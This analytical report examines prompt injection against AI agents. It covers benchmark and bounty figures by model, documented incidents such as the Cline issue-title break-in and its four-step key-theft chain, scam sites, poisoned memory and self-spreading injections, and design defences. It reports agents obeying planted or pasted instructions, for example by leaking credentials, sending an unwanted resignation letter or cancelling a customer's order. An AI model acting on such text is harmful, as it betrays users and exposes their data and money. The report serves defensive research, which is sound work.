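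The September browser test used 110 scenarios instead of 129. Auto mode stopped every attack on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and let one through on Fable 5 after an older model took over. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, 20 of them after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 handled only about 11% of the attempts, so an attack was nearly twenty times as likely to succeed when Opus 4.8 answered as when Fable 5.1 did.

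### Newer models that did worse

Resistance does not rise steadily with each release. Opus 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5 and came out about three weeks later, but Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better in the coding and browser tests. Against the stronger coding attacker, the gap was 90.9% to 19.5%.

The ranking of models depends heavily on the test. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. But in the browser test, attackers still succeeded in 29.7% of attempts, almost as often as against Opus 4.8. A company that relied on the Gray Swan score to choose a model for a browser agent could have badly underestimated the risk.

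Thinking cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browsing. Anthropic does not explain the difference. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to detect an attack, but also more chances to conclude that it should follow a plausible instruction.

OpenAI's flagship model improved little from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 on the July benchmark. Attackers had a 20.8% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against GPT-5.5 and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. The other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did worse than GPT-5.5, at 30.4% and 43.9%. A product that moves from an older flagship to a newer, cheaper model could therefore become easier to hijack. Sonnet 5 is a counterexample, so cheaper models aren't necessarily easier to hijack.

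Later releases brought smaller changes, according to Anthropic's summaries. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 shows that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better in every prompt injection test reported, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Even Fable 5.1's scores are now for a superseded model, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its replacement on 9 November.

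### Live bounties

Anthropic and Gray Swan have also paid people to attack models directly. This kind of test is the closest to how publicly disclosed bugs are found, because skilled people try anything that might work and revise their attacks when they fail. Unlike an ordinary bounty programme, it also records the attempts that earned no reward.

Anthropic first used such a bounty for the Opus 4.8 card and repeated it for Sonnet 5. The second round lasted one week and had 11 new scenarios: four in coding, four in tool use and three in computer use. Participants competed for a pool of prizes without knowing which model they were attacking. Each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model, so nobody could inflate the total by repeating an attack.

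The Claude models ran at high thinking effort and without the protections in Anthropic's products. Other companies' models ran in their publicly available form. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were not tested because Anthropic had withdrawn them in response to a US export control order.

The middle column shows the percentage of valid attempts that succeeded in the Sonnet 5 round. Dividing 100 by that percentage gives the average number of valid attempts per success.

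| Model | Success rate | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | 526 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | 526 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | 71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% | 32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% | 15 |
| Weakest model tested | 14.29% | 7 |

Hijacking Sonnet 5 took about seven times as many attempts as hijacking Sonnet 4.6. This is probably the best direct evidence that attackers have to search harder for each successful attack, because people were adapting to the models and the scenarios were new. It doesn't show whether successful attacks had become scarce or just harder to think of. The gap between vendors was larger. One company's model took 526 attempts to hijack and another's took 15, which gives attackers an obvious reason to choose the second.

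Most of Sonnet 5's improvement over Sonnet 4.6 was in coding, where the attack success rate fell from 3.3% to 0.1%. The rate fell from 0.83% to 0.35% in tool use and from 0.45% to 0.07% in computer use. Opus 4.8 had the same overall result as Sonnet 5, but its rates were 0.41% in coding, zero in tool use and 0.07% in computer use.

The bounty and the automated tests showed changes in the same direction but of different sizes. In coding, Opus 4.8 was about four times as easy to hijack as Sonnet 5 for the bounty's participants and more than twenty times as easy for the earlier version of Shade. Shade had trained on older Claude models, so its methods may have suited Opus 4.8 better.

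The participants' average of 526 attempts per success is not a reliable estimate of how many an attack on a product would take. Some attempts were probably careless, and the best participants may have needed far fewer. The participants also had only a week, and results from the stronger version of Shade show how much more a better-prepared attacker can find. However, a real attacker would have to get past the product's safeguards as well as the model.

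The newest models have no published results from this kind of test. In July Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5, and the Fable 5.1 card in September did not report one. Fable 5.1's benchmark score improved greatly, but there is no public record of what skilled attackers could do against it.

### OpenAI's automated attacker and the missing figures

In December 2025 OpenAI described an automated attacker for Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to write successful prompt injections. It can test a draft in a simulator, which returns a record of the Atlas agent's reasoning and actions, then revise the draft and try again. This gives OpenAI an important advantage over outsiders, who can usually see only the agent's actions, and may help it find some weaknesses first.

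In one attack OpenAI discovered, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist attacks found the same way and strengthened the safeguards around it.

This approach addresses the warning from Nasr and colleagues because the attacker practises on the model it is trying to beat. But OpenAI gave only an example of the method and did not publish the attacker's success rates before and after the new training, so outsiders can't tell how much harder the agent became to hijack. GPT-5.6 had similar training, yet Sol did only slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the July benchmark.

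Few vendors publish figures that allow comparison over time. When VentureBeat examined the subject after the release of Opus 4.6, it singled out Anthropic for publishing numbers. The attack success rates given here for OpenAI's and Google's models also come from Anthropic's system cards, so the public record of those companies' progress depends on what a competitor chose to publish.

| Test | Who ran the attacks | Could the attacker adapt to the newest model? |
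|---|---|---|
| Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark | Gray Swan | No, it replays attacks from contests |
| Coding test with the earlier Shade | Gray Swan | No, it trained on earlier Claude models |
| Browser test | Anthropic | No, the attacks were written against Opus 4.7 |
| Live bounty for Sonnet 5 | Contest participants, hosted by Gray Swan | Yes |
| Atlas attacker | OpenAI | Yes, but without published success rates |

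Anthropic benefits commercially when Claude does well in tests, and it decides which tests to report. Gray Swan sells this kind of testing to AI companies. These interests do not make the numbers wrong, and Anthropic did publish the 90.9% result for a model it was selling. But outsiders cannot rerun the browser test or see how many scenarios Anthropic considered and dropped. They also cannot compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 4.8 on the enlarged benchmark, because the September card no longer covered some of the older models.

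## Attacks observed in real use

Researchers and paid testers carried out nearly all the hijacks described so far. Security companies have looked for criminal attacks mainly by scanning web pages for planted instructions and by monitoring what their customers' AI systems read. Both methods find attempts, but somebody has to investigate a particular incident to learn whether the agent obeyed and whether anyone lost anything. Few such investigations are public.

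### Planted text on web pages

In April 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive that takes a monthly snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Google first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as a line addressed to any AI reading the page. It then used its Gemini model to classify each passage by its purpose and whether it looked out of place, and people checked the results. The extra steps were needed because most of the initial matches were harmless, including research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

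Most of the real injections had aims other than theft. Some were pranks to make assistants change their tone. Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them, and other site owners asked for extra context in AI summaries. One site tried to waste visiting agents' time by sending them to a page that never finished loading. Google classed text as malicious if it was meant to steal data or damage the user's computer. It found few attempts at data theft, and the example it published was a site owner's experiment. Several pages contained commands to delete all the user's files, but Google thought these commands were unlikely to work.

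The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise might be chance if the counts were small (from 25 pages to 33, for example), but not if they were in the thousands.

Google also found no significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. This is good evidence that criminals were not yet copying those techniques across the open web, but the search was better at finding crude attacks than subtle ones. The EchoLeak email never mentioned AI, so a search for typical phrases would probably have missed it. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and cannot include private emails or shared documents, which many of the researchers' attacks used as entry points.

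Other scans suggest that planted instructions exist but are rare. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 planted instructions, or one for every 78,000 addresses. About 70% were in parts of the page that visitors never see. The report also cites ten verified attempts to commit fraud, destroy data or steal access keys.

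### Check Point's fivefold rise

Check Point's own figures come from a product that inspects prompts sent to AI models and flags those it judges malicious. A detection does not mean that the model obeyed the prompt or that anyone confirmed an attack. Check Point Research reported in July that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026. They approached 1% of observed prompts in May, which implies roughly 0.2% in March. Detections of short malicious prompts stayed about the same.

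Check Point treats the rise as a sign of indirect injection because long prompts often contain web pages, documents or the output of other tools. This is plausible, but length does not show who wrote the text. According to the report, agents were also reading more outside material during those months, and a detector has more chances to make a mistake in a twenty-page document than in a one-line question. Google's experience with harmless matches suggests such mistakes could be common. The report's chart plots separate rates for short and long prompts, so the 1% may not be a share of all prompts. Two months is also a short period to infer a trend from.

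Check Point's marketing made the claim more strongly than the report did. The report describes the pattern as "consistent with" indirect injection becoming an operational threat, while Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026) has the headline "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months". A Check Point (2026) blog post gives the same figure, then recommends the company's product to protect agents against prompt injection. The measurement may still be sound, but the company had a reason to prefer the more alarming interpretation.

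### Live scams without a proven victim

Some planted text clearly comes from criminals. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company found on live websites. One site posed as the documentation for a Python software library and used keywords to rise in search results. Its hidden text told visiting agents that they needed a $3 developer licence to fix an error, and gave them ways to pay by card or cryptocurrency. The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told models to present it as the official DeBank site.

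Zscaler tested both sites on 26 models. Four of them paid for the fake licence when run in an agent with a payment tool, no spending limit and no real money. Two accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine in some conditions, but none did when they could also see the real site. Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact", although the payments took place in its own sandbox.

The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site requested. Zscaler suggests that these payments came from earlier attacks. The licence scam also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size would not prove that an agent had made it. Yet the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public list of incidents, states that the campaigns resulted in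 financial losses. Anyone using that list to count successful thefts would include these two attempts.

Criminals have also targeted AI systems that check content. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page with hidden text meant to make an automated reviewer approve its advertisements. It was the first such case Unit 42 had observed.

### The Cline break-in

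The best-documented hijack outside a test affected Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of users. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up a second agent, based on Claude, to sort the bug reports that people posted on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the software copied its title directly into Claude's prompt. Claude could also run commands. Security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how one malicious title could lead to the theft of the keys that Cline used to publish its software:

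1. The title persuades Claude to install a package, which runs the attacker's code.
2. That code fills the project's cache, a store of files that automated jobs share, with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub then deletes the genuine files to make room.
3. The attacker's code puts altered files in their place.
4. A separate job that publishes a test version of Cline every night loads the altered files, which send its publishing keys to the attacker.

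The sorting agent had no access to those keys, so limiting its permissions had seemed to limit the danger. The keys for the nightly test version could also publish the version that ordinary users install.

Khan tried the first step on a copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time. The same model had resisted most single attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark. An average across many scenarios poorly predicts how a particular agent will behave when its job already involves running commands.

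Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach Cline. After Khan published the details on 9 February, Cline removed the sorting agent within about half an hour. But somebody had already used the flaw. Michael Bargury recovered a deleted bug report from a public archive of GitHub activity and described it in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). An unknown account had posted the report on 28 January, and its title closely resembled one Khan had used in a public test project. About five minutes later, the attacker closed the report and changed its title to "user error". Khan separately found failures in Cline's nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February that fitted the next stage of the attack.

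Cline tried to cancel the stolen keys but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February somebody used the still-active key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, as the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), confirms. This version was available for eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent, on users' computers without asking. It had about 4,000 downloads, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Fewer machines than the headline suggests may have been affected, because one machine can download a package several times.

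Cline correctly says that the release contained no malicious code, and adds that its editor extensions were unaffected. But thousands of downloads included powerful software that nobody had requested, and an attacker could have used the same key to distribute something much worse.

The attacker was probably not a criminal. Bargury found that the same account had, the day before, targeted a test project that New Relic had set up for bug hunters to attack. The harmless payload also fits someone trying to prove a point. The connection between the January account and the February release is an inference, but it is a strong one because the release used a key that the January attack would have exposed.

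### Malware that takes over coding agents

Criminal malware has also taken control of agents, usually after reaching a developer's computer. Check Point Research found that a settings file in a software project could make Claude Code run an attacker's command as soon as a developer opened the project. That flaw was fixed, but months later a worm (malware that copies itself between machines) installed itself permanently in Claude Code and other AI coding tools. Another worm, GlassWorm, copied itself into packages for MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools, in more than 150 code repositories. Such worms steal access keys as they spread.

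These attacks are confirmed and caused real harm, but they are weak evidence of whether models have become harder to fool. The malware changes the settings or tools that an agent trusts, so it does not need to persuade the model that a stranger's request came from the user. The same is true of the attacks on the Flowise framework. The figure of 150 GitHub repositories shows how far GlassWorm spread, not how many agents it controlled, which is harder to count.

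### Injection tools for sale

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools now sold on closed criminal forums that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions for AI assistants. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. A calendar invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it, and an assistant may read the instructions while summarising the day's meetings. One sample contained instructions to upload data and then delete the instructions themselves.

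The tools vary in quality. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would read the hidden text in one of the PDFs, because of where the seller put it. In August 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that Proofpoint had found no specific attacks that used the tools. Proofpoint sells protection against this type of attack, so its statement that criminals were still testing is more credible than a warning would have been.

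The same article covers a report by the security company Trellix on other AI tools for sale, including one that plans ransomware attacks and MessiahGPT, a chatbot advertised as having no ethical limits. These tools help criminals attack ordinary systems and do not hijack anyone's agent. Advertisements are poor evidence of what a tool can do. Rapid7 (2026) notes that independent checks of one such product's abilities are limited, and Check Point Research reports that criminals themselves complained about the quality of chatbots built for crime.

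### Why there are few known losses

Attempts, successful hijacks and losses are different quantities. An agent may never read the planted text, the model may ignore it, or a safeguard may block the resulting action. If a theft succeeds, the victim has to notice it and tell someone before it becomes a public case. Each of the four situations in these invented figures would produce one public case.

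| | Good defences | Poor detection | Unreported cases | Easier alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious texts that agents read | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that cause a loss | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Losses | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Losses that victims notice | 5 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Cases that become public | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Zscaler's test, 22 of the 26 models did not pay, which is some evidence of good defences. OpenAI also says its models refuse most known attacks. However, most of the planted text that Google found was crude, and stopping crude attacks is a weak test of defences.

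Detection is poor in some products. An employer had no way to see ShadowLeak's outgoing request. None of the antivirus products on the scanning site VirusTotal flagged the PDF that Proofpoint examined. Khan had told Cline of its flaw four weeks before the attack, but Cline still did not notice the break-in. The stolen key still worked when Cline later assured users that no action was necessary.

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about an attack, and a vendor that runs an agent on its own servers may hold the only useful records. Nobody can estimate the number of unreported cases from public information. Theft of money should be easier to notice than theft of data, because an unexpected payment shows up on a statement, while a copied file stays where it was. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore better evidence that payment fraud is rare than that data theft is rare.

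The public evidence best supports the idea that criminals have easier ways to make money. Proofpoint thinks they have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such scam, in which people install what looks like an AI trading agent and get malware that replaces their cryptocurrency wallets with fake ones. Criminals can also run their own agents instead of hijacking other people's. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports a campaign that used Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models to attack companies directly.

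Broader data on break-ins is consistent with this. Checkmarx's *Fears of Advanced AI Attacks Haven’t Materialized, but There’s Still a Threat* (2026) reviews figures from Mandiant, Verizon and Microsoft, which still attribute breaches to familiar causes such as unpatched software and stolen passwords. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on a customer base of more than 625,000 organisations, calls evidence of entirely new types of attack "limited rather than absent". However, investigators may record a hijack under a familiar cause. If they looked only at the last step of the Cline attack, they would see a stolen publishing key, and would need the deleted bug report to learn that an agent had helped to steal it.

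## What the record predicts for more autonomous agents

Criminals have had little need to hijack agents so far, because deceiving people still works well. That may change as companies let agents do more without supervision. An agent becomes more autonomous when it works for longer, asks for approval less often, can use more accounts and tools, remembers more between tasks, or deals with other agents. These changes affect different steps in a hijack.

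| Change | Link affected | What it does for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | Entry point | The agent reads more pages, messages and files in each task |
| Fewer approvals | Harmful action | Nobody checks the action before it happens |
| Wider permissions | Permission or tool | A hijacked agent can reach more data and cause more damage |
| Lasting memory | Entry point and compliance | Planted text returns in later tasks, when the agent may trust it as its own notes |
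| Contact with other agents | Entry point and outbound channel | One hijacked agent can pass instructions to others |

### Expected harm

A simple model shows how these changes compete with improvements in the models' resistance:

H = R × X × S × D

Here H is the expected harm, R is the number of runs (tasks that agents carry out), and X is the average number of hostile exposures per run (times an agent reads text planted by an attacker). S is the chance that one exposure leads to a hijack, and D is the average damage from a hijack.

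Suppose a vendor's agents complete a million runs a year and meet one planted instruction in every 100 runs. If 0.5% of those instructions succeed, attackers hijack 50 runs. The vendor then trains a better model that cuts the success rate to 0.2%, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on a single attempt in Gray Swan's July benchmark. But customers now give the agents longer tasks, and the agents meet ten times as many planted instructions. Attackers hijack 200 runs, four times as many as before, even though each attack is less likely to work.

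To keep the number of hijacks at 50, the vendor would have to cut the success rate tenfold, to 0.05%. In general, the success rate has to fall by the same factor as the product of the other three quantities grows. If the number of runs also doubled and the damage per hijack tripled, the vendor would have to cut the success rate 60-fold, to about 0.008%.

The next table varies the assumptions but keeps the number of runs the same. Each row starts from a success rate of 0.5%.

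| Scenario | Hostile exposures | New success rate | Damage per hijack | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | ×10 | 0.2% | Unchanged | ×4 |
| Exposures only double | ×2 | 0.2% | Unchanged | ×0.8 |
| Break-even | ×10 | 0.05% | Unchanged | ×1 |
| Agents get wider permissions | ×10 | 0.2% | ×5 | ×20 |
| Attackers improve faster than the model | ×10 | 2% | Unchanged | ×40 |
| The vendor limits what a hijack can do | ×10 | 0.2% | ÷10 | ×0.4 |

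Exposures are the hardest quantity to estimate. The web study that Check Point cited found one planted instruction for every 78,000 addresses. At that rate, an agent that opens ten pages per task would encounter one every 7,800 tasks, and an agent that opens a thousand pages per task would encounter one every 78. Most planted text on the web is not meant to steal anything, but an attacker can also email a particular company's agent instead of waiting for it to visit the right page. Attackers would also plant more text if hijacking became profitable, so a model that is harder to hijack could reduce exposures as well as the success rate.

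Using averages can also understate the expected loss when the agents that face the most attacks have the most to lose. Suppose half of all agents encounter one planted instruction a year and would lose $100 if hijacked, while the other half encounter ten and would lose $1,000 each time. Before accounting for the success rate, the average yearly loss is $5,050 per agent, but multiplying average exposure by average damage gives only $3,025. An agent that answers a company's support email probably belongs in the second half, since it reads strangers' messages all day and needs access to customer records.

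### Longer runs, fewer approvals and wider permissions

There is little direct evidence on whether long runs make hijacking more common. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. No attacker was involved, but tests built around short tasks could likewise miss hijacks. Long runs also allow more ambitious attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker could steer a browser agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.

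Asking users to approve an agent's actions protects them less than one might expect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of the requests they saw, and that they paid less attention to each request as the number grew. Most requests were presumably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. The share of harmful requests that users refused would be a better measure, but Anthropic does not give it. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often.

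Some attacks never trigger a suspicious approval request. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an Invariant Labs demonstration in which a malicious tool changed how an agent used a WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved. In other cases, approval is the only safeguard. Constantin notes that the fake-click flaw in Claude for Chrome became critical once a user had turned approvals off.

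Permissions are growing quickly. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected "out of hand" the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Two experiments suggest what can go wrong:

- The security company Varonis gave an OpenClaw agent access to a Gmail account that contained realistic but fake company data. An email from an impostor posing as a team leader mentioned an urgent production problem, and the agent searched the inbox for login details and forwarded them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys*.
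- OpenAI tested GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models, on an agent that runs a vending machine in its office. As OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) recounts, GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy, then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

Neither agent needed a software flaw to cause harm. Each used powers that its owner had given it for ordinary work.

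An internal security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 provided an even clearer example. A researcher sent an employee what looked like a colleague's request for help, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine set-up work, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The employee ran it. When the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

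This was a direct prompt injection, because the instructions came from the user. Training a model to distrust web pages and emails would not have helped, and Anthropic points out that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. The result can't be compared with benchmark rates below 1%, because the team repeated one successful prompt instead of trying 25 different ones. But it shows that a resistant model can be almost defenceless when an attacker reaches it through someone it is supposed to obey. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials where Claude could not read them.

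### Poisoned memory

ZombieAgent showed that a hijack can outlast a chat if the agent saves the attacker's text to its memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a similar attack on personal assistants. The planted memory does nothing until the user asks for the kind of task the attacker expected, such as sending an email. The assistant then retrieves the memory, treats it as reliable, and may add the attacker's address to the message.

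*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each stage separately. The researchers hid text in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and tried to make six models save a false memory about the user. One AI model wrote the attacks and another criticised the failed ones, until they had a template that worked with many documents and false memories. The researchers then began new conversations without the document and checked whether the agent retrieved the memory and acted on it.

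The table covers false memories meant to change what an agent does, in a set-up where a separate program managed the memory. The later task was related to the false memory. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Model | Saved the memory | Retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% |
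| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 63% |

When the researchers combined the stages themselves, they got a range of 3% to 66%. Nearly all the difference between models came from the first stage. Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved the false memory, but once the memory was there, the model acted on it more than half the time.

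The success rate fell to between 0% and 5% when the later task was unrelated to the false memory. However, the risk accumulates because a saved memory can affect any later task. For most of the models, a saved memory had roughly a 2% chance of affecting an unrelated task. If tasks were independent, it would have a 64% chance of affecting at least one of the next 50 (1 − 0.98^50). The true figure is probably lower, since some memories will never fit any of the user's tasks.

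The software around the model also mattered. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every planted memory in a set-up resembling ChatGPT's, but fewer in those resembling Claude's and Gemini's. The team also tried some attacks on the companies' real websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. Those attacks had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result shows the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

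Carefully worded warnings in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. With the best wording, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of the false memories meant to influence its conversations, down from 95%. When the attacking model could adapt its attacks to the warning, the rate rose to 64.6%. The same warning kept Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at zero even against these adapted attacks.

Planted memories do not reliably fade with use. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested two agents after up to five harmless tasks and found no general decline in the attack's success. Five tasks is a short test for an assistant that someone may use for years. An agent can also copy a false memory into new entries, which would remain after the original was deleted. *MemoryDojo* (2026) counts these copies separately from the original.

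Not every study found a large effect. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, 2026) gave coding agents malicious project notes telling them to leave out security checks. Across 36 programming tasks, the share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Eight points is about three tasks, so the differences could be chance. Agents that recognised the notes as an attack still wrote vulnerable code, perhaps because they often do so without being attacked. Earlier results may also have overstated the risk. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* cites an attack called MINJA that planted memories more than 95% of the time, but a later paper notes that it was tested under idealised conditions.

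To reduce the danger, the security company Forcepoint proposes storing every memory with its source and a risk score, according to TechRadar. Bank details, a previously unknown contact or instructions about future behaviour would raise the score, and the user would have to confirm any memory that contradicted an existing one. These checks would make attacks harder, but a memory that passed them would influence the agent as much as before.

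*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) favours information flow control, an older technique in which software tracks where data came from and restricts its use based on that source. In its example, a help-desk agent reads a log entry from an outsider claiming that a user called Bob is an administrator. The agent gives Bob administrator rights and records them in its memory, so a later session also treats him as an administrator. If the claim had kept a label showing that it came from an outsider, the software could have refused to use it as a reason for granting access.

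### Instructions that spread between agents

An instruction that makes an agent copy it to other agents could turn one successful hijack into many. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) recounts earlier research in which such instructions spread between email assistants that automatically store incoming mail and reuse it in replies. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had also found self-copying injections. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied them into their own emails and files, but only in simulations.

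*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how far such instructions can spread. In one experiment, an infected agent had a short conversation with a clean one. The software then wiped both agents' contexts, so the instruction could survive only in a file. The agents that became infected went on to meet new clean agents, and this repeated for several rounds. To find effective instructions, the researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite the ones that had spread best.

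If an infected agent has a chance p of infecting each agent it meets, the infection tends to grow when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. Agents that had copied the instruction into the file of standing orders they read at every start infected 55% of the agents they met, so two meetings would be enough. Agents that had saved it in another file, which they often overlooked when they restarted, infected only 17% and would need about six meetings. An agent that can edit its own standing orders is therefore much more dangerous to the agents it meets.

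Several results suggest that the risk is still limited:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the instructions and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4, however, was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.
- An instruction to steal secrets failed completely on Haiku 4.5 after several trials, although it had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.
- Agents with a task to do often got distracted and forgot to pass the instruction on.
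- In a simulated social network, text instructions alone did not spread, and the researchers found no very successful spread on Moltbook, a real social network for agents.
- A short warning about self-spreading ideas prevented infection, even when the researchers tried to develop instructions that would overcome it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also planted the instruction in the first agent themselves, so they did not measure how easily an outsider could start an outbreak. The warning takes almost no effort to add and seems well worth including. But the memory experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues show that a warning in the prompt can fail on some models once the attacker adapts to it, and this warning may not have been tested as thoroughly against such attacks.

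Malicious text can reach many agents without copying itself. When Anthropic's staff discussed the February exercise on Slack, they posted the prompt used to steal the credentials. After someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, the staff added a distinctive marker so they would notice if an agent picked up the text. Anthropic also worries about agents that delegate reading to helper agents. A helper can protect the main agent by returning only the facts it needs. But if the main agent trusts the helper's report more than the original web page, an attacker who fools the helper gains that extra trust.

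### Can models become resistant enough?

Some people think better training will solve most of the problem. The LessWrong commentary on Claude Fable 5.1 called prompt injection nearly solved, and OpenAI has had some of the best evidence for that view since July. It trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models against each other, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while finishing their tasks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, it failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, with no loss of ordinary abilities.

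If defences improved sixfold every four months, they would improve 216-fold in a year. That would far more than offset a tenfold rise in exposures, even with some increase in runs and wider permissions. Anthropic's results are consistent with a sixfold improvement, since Fable 5.1 failed about a sixth as often as Opus 5 against individual attacks in Gray Swan's enlarged benchmark.

The main weakness of this argument is that S depends on the attacker as well as the model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then used GPT-Red to measure the model's resistance, so the attacker's methods were familiar even though the test scenarios were new. Results from outside OpenAI were less favourable. Sol did only slightly better than GPT-5.5 on Gray Swan's July benchmark, and Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word still worked on GPT-5.6. A stronger version of Gray Swan's attacker also did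 far better against Claude models than the earlier version did.

GPT-Red's results show how much a weaker search can miss. In a copy of an earlier public contest, it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, which gives defenders an advantage for now, but others can train attack models too, though perhaps with less computing power.

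OpenAI and David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both doubt that prompt injection will ever be fully solved. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting, as scammers do, and wants to make attacks steadily harder to carry out.

Optimists can reply that defences don't need to be perfect. Banks accept some card fraud because cards are useful and the losses are small enough to cover. Whether agents are similar depends mostly on the damage a hijack can do. At a success rate of 0.05%, an attack that could cost a shopper $20 has an expected cost of one cent per exposure. If the attack could instead destroy a database worth $1 million, the expected cost would be $500. Training might therefore soon be good enough for the shopping agent, but an agent able to destroy the database would need some other protection.

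### Limiting the damage by design

Anthropic argues that developers should first restrict what an agent can do and only then try to influence what it tries to do. SmarterArticles makes the same argument more bluntly, telling companies to assume that attackers will succeed. The best reason for this approach is that a firm restriction works however the attacker got in. Keeping the cloud credentials out of Claude's reach would have stopped the February attack, a planted email or a mistake by Claude itself.

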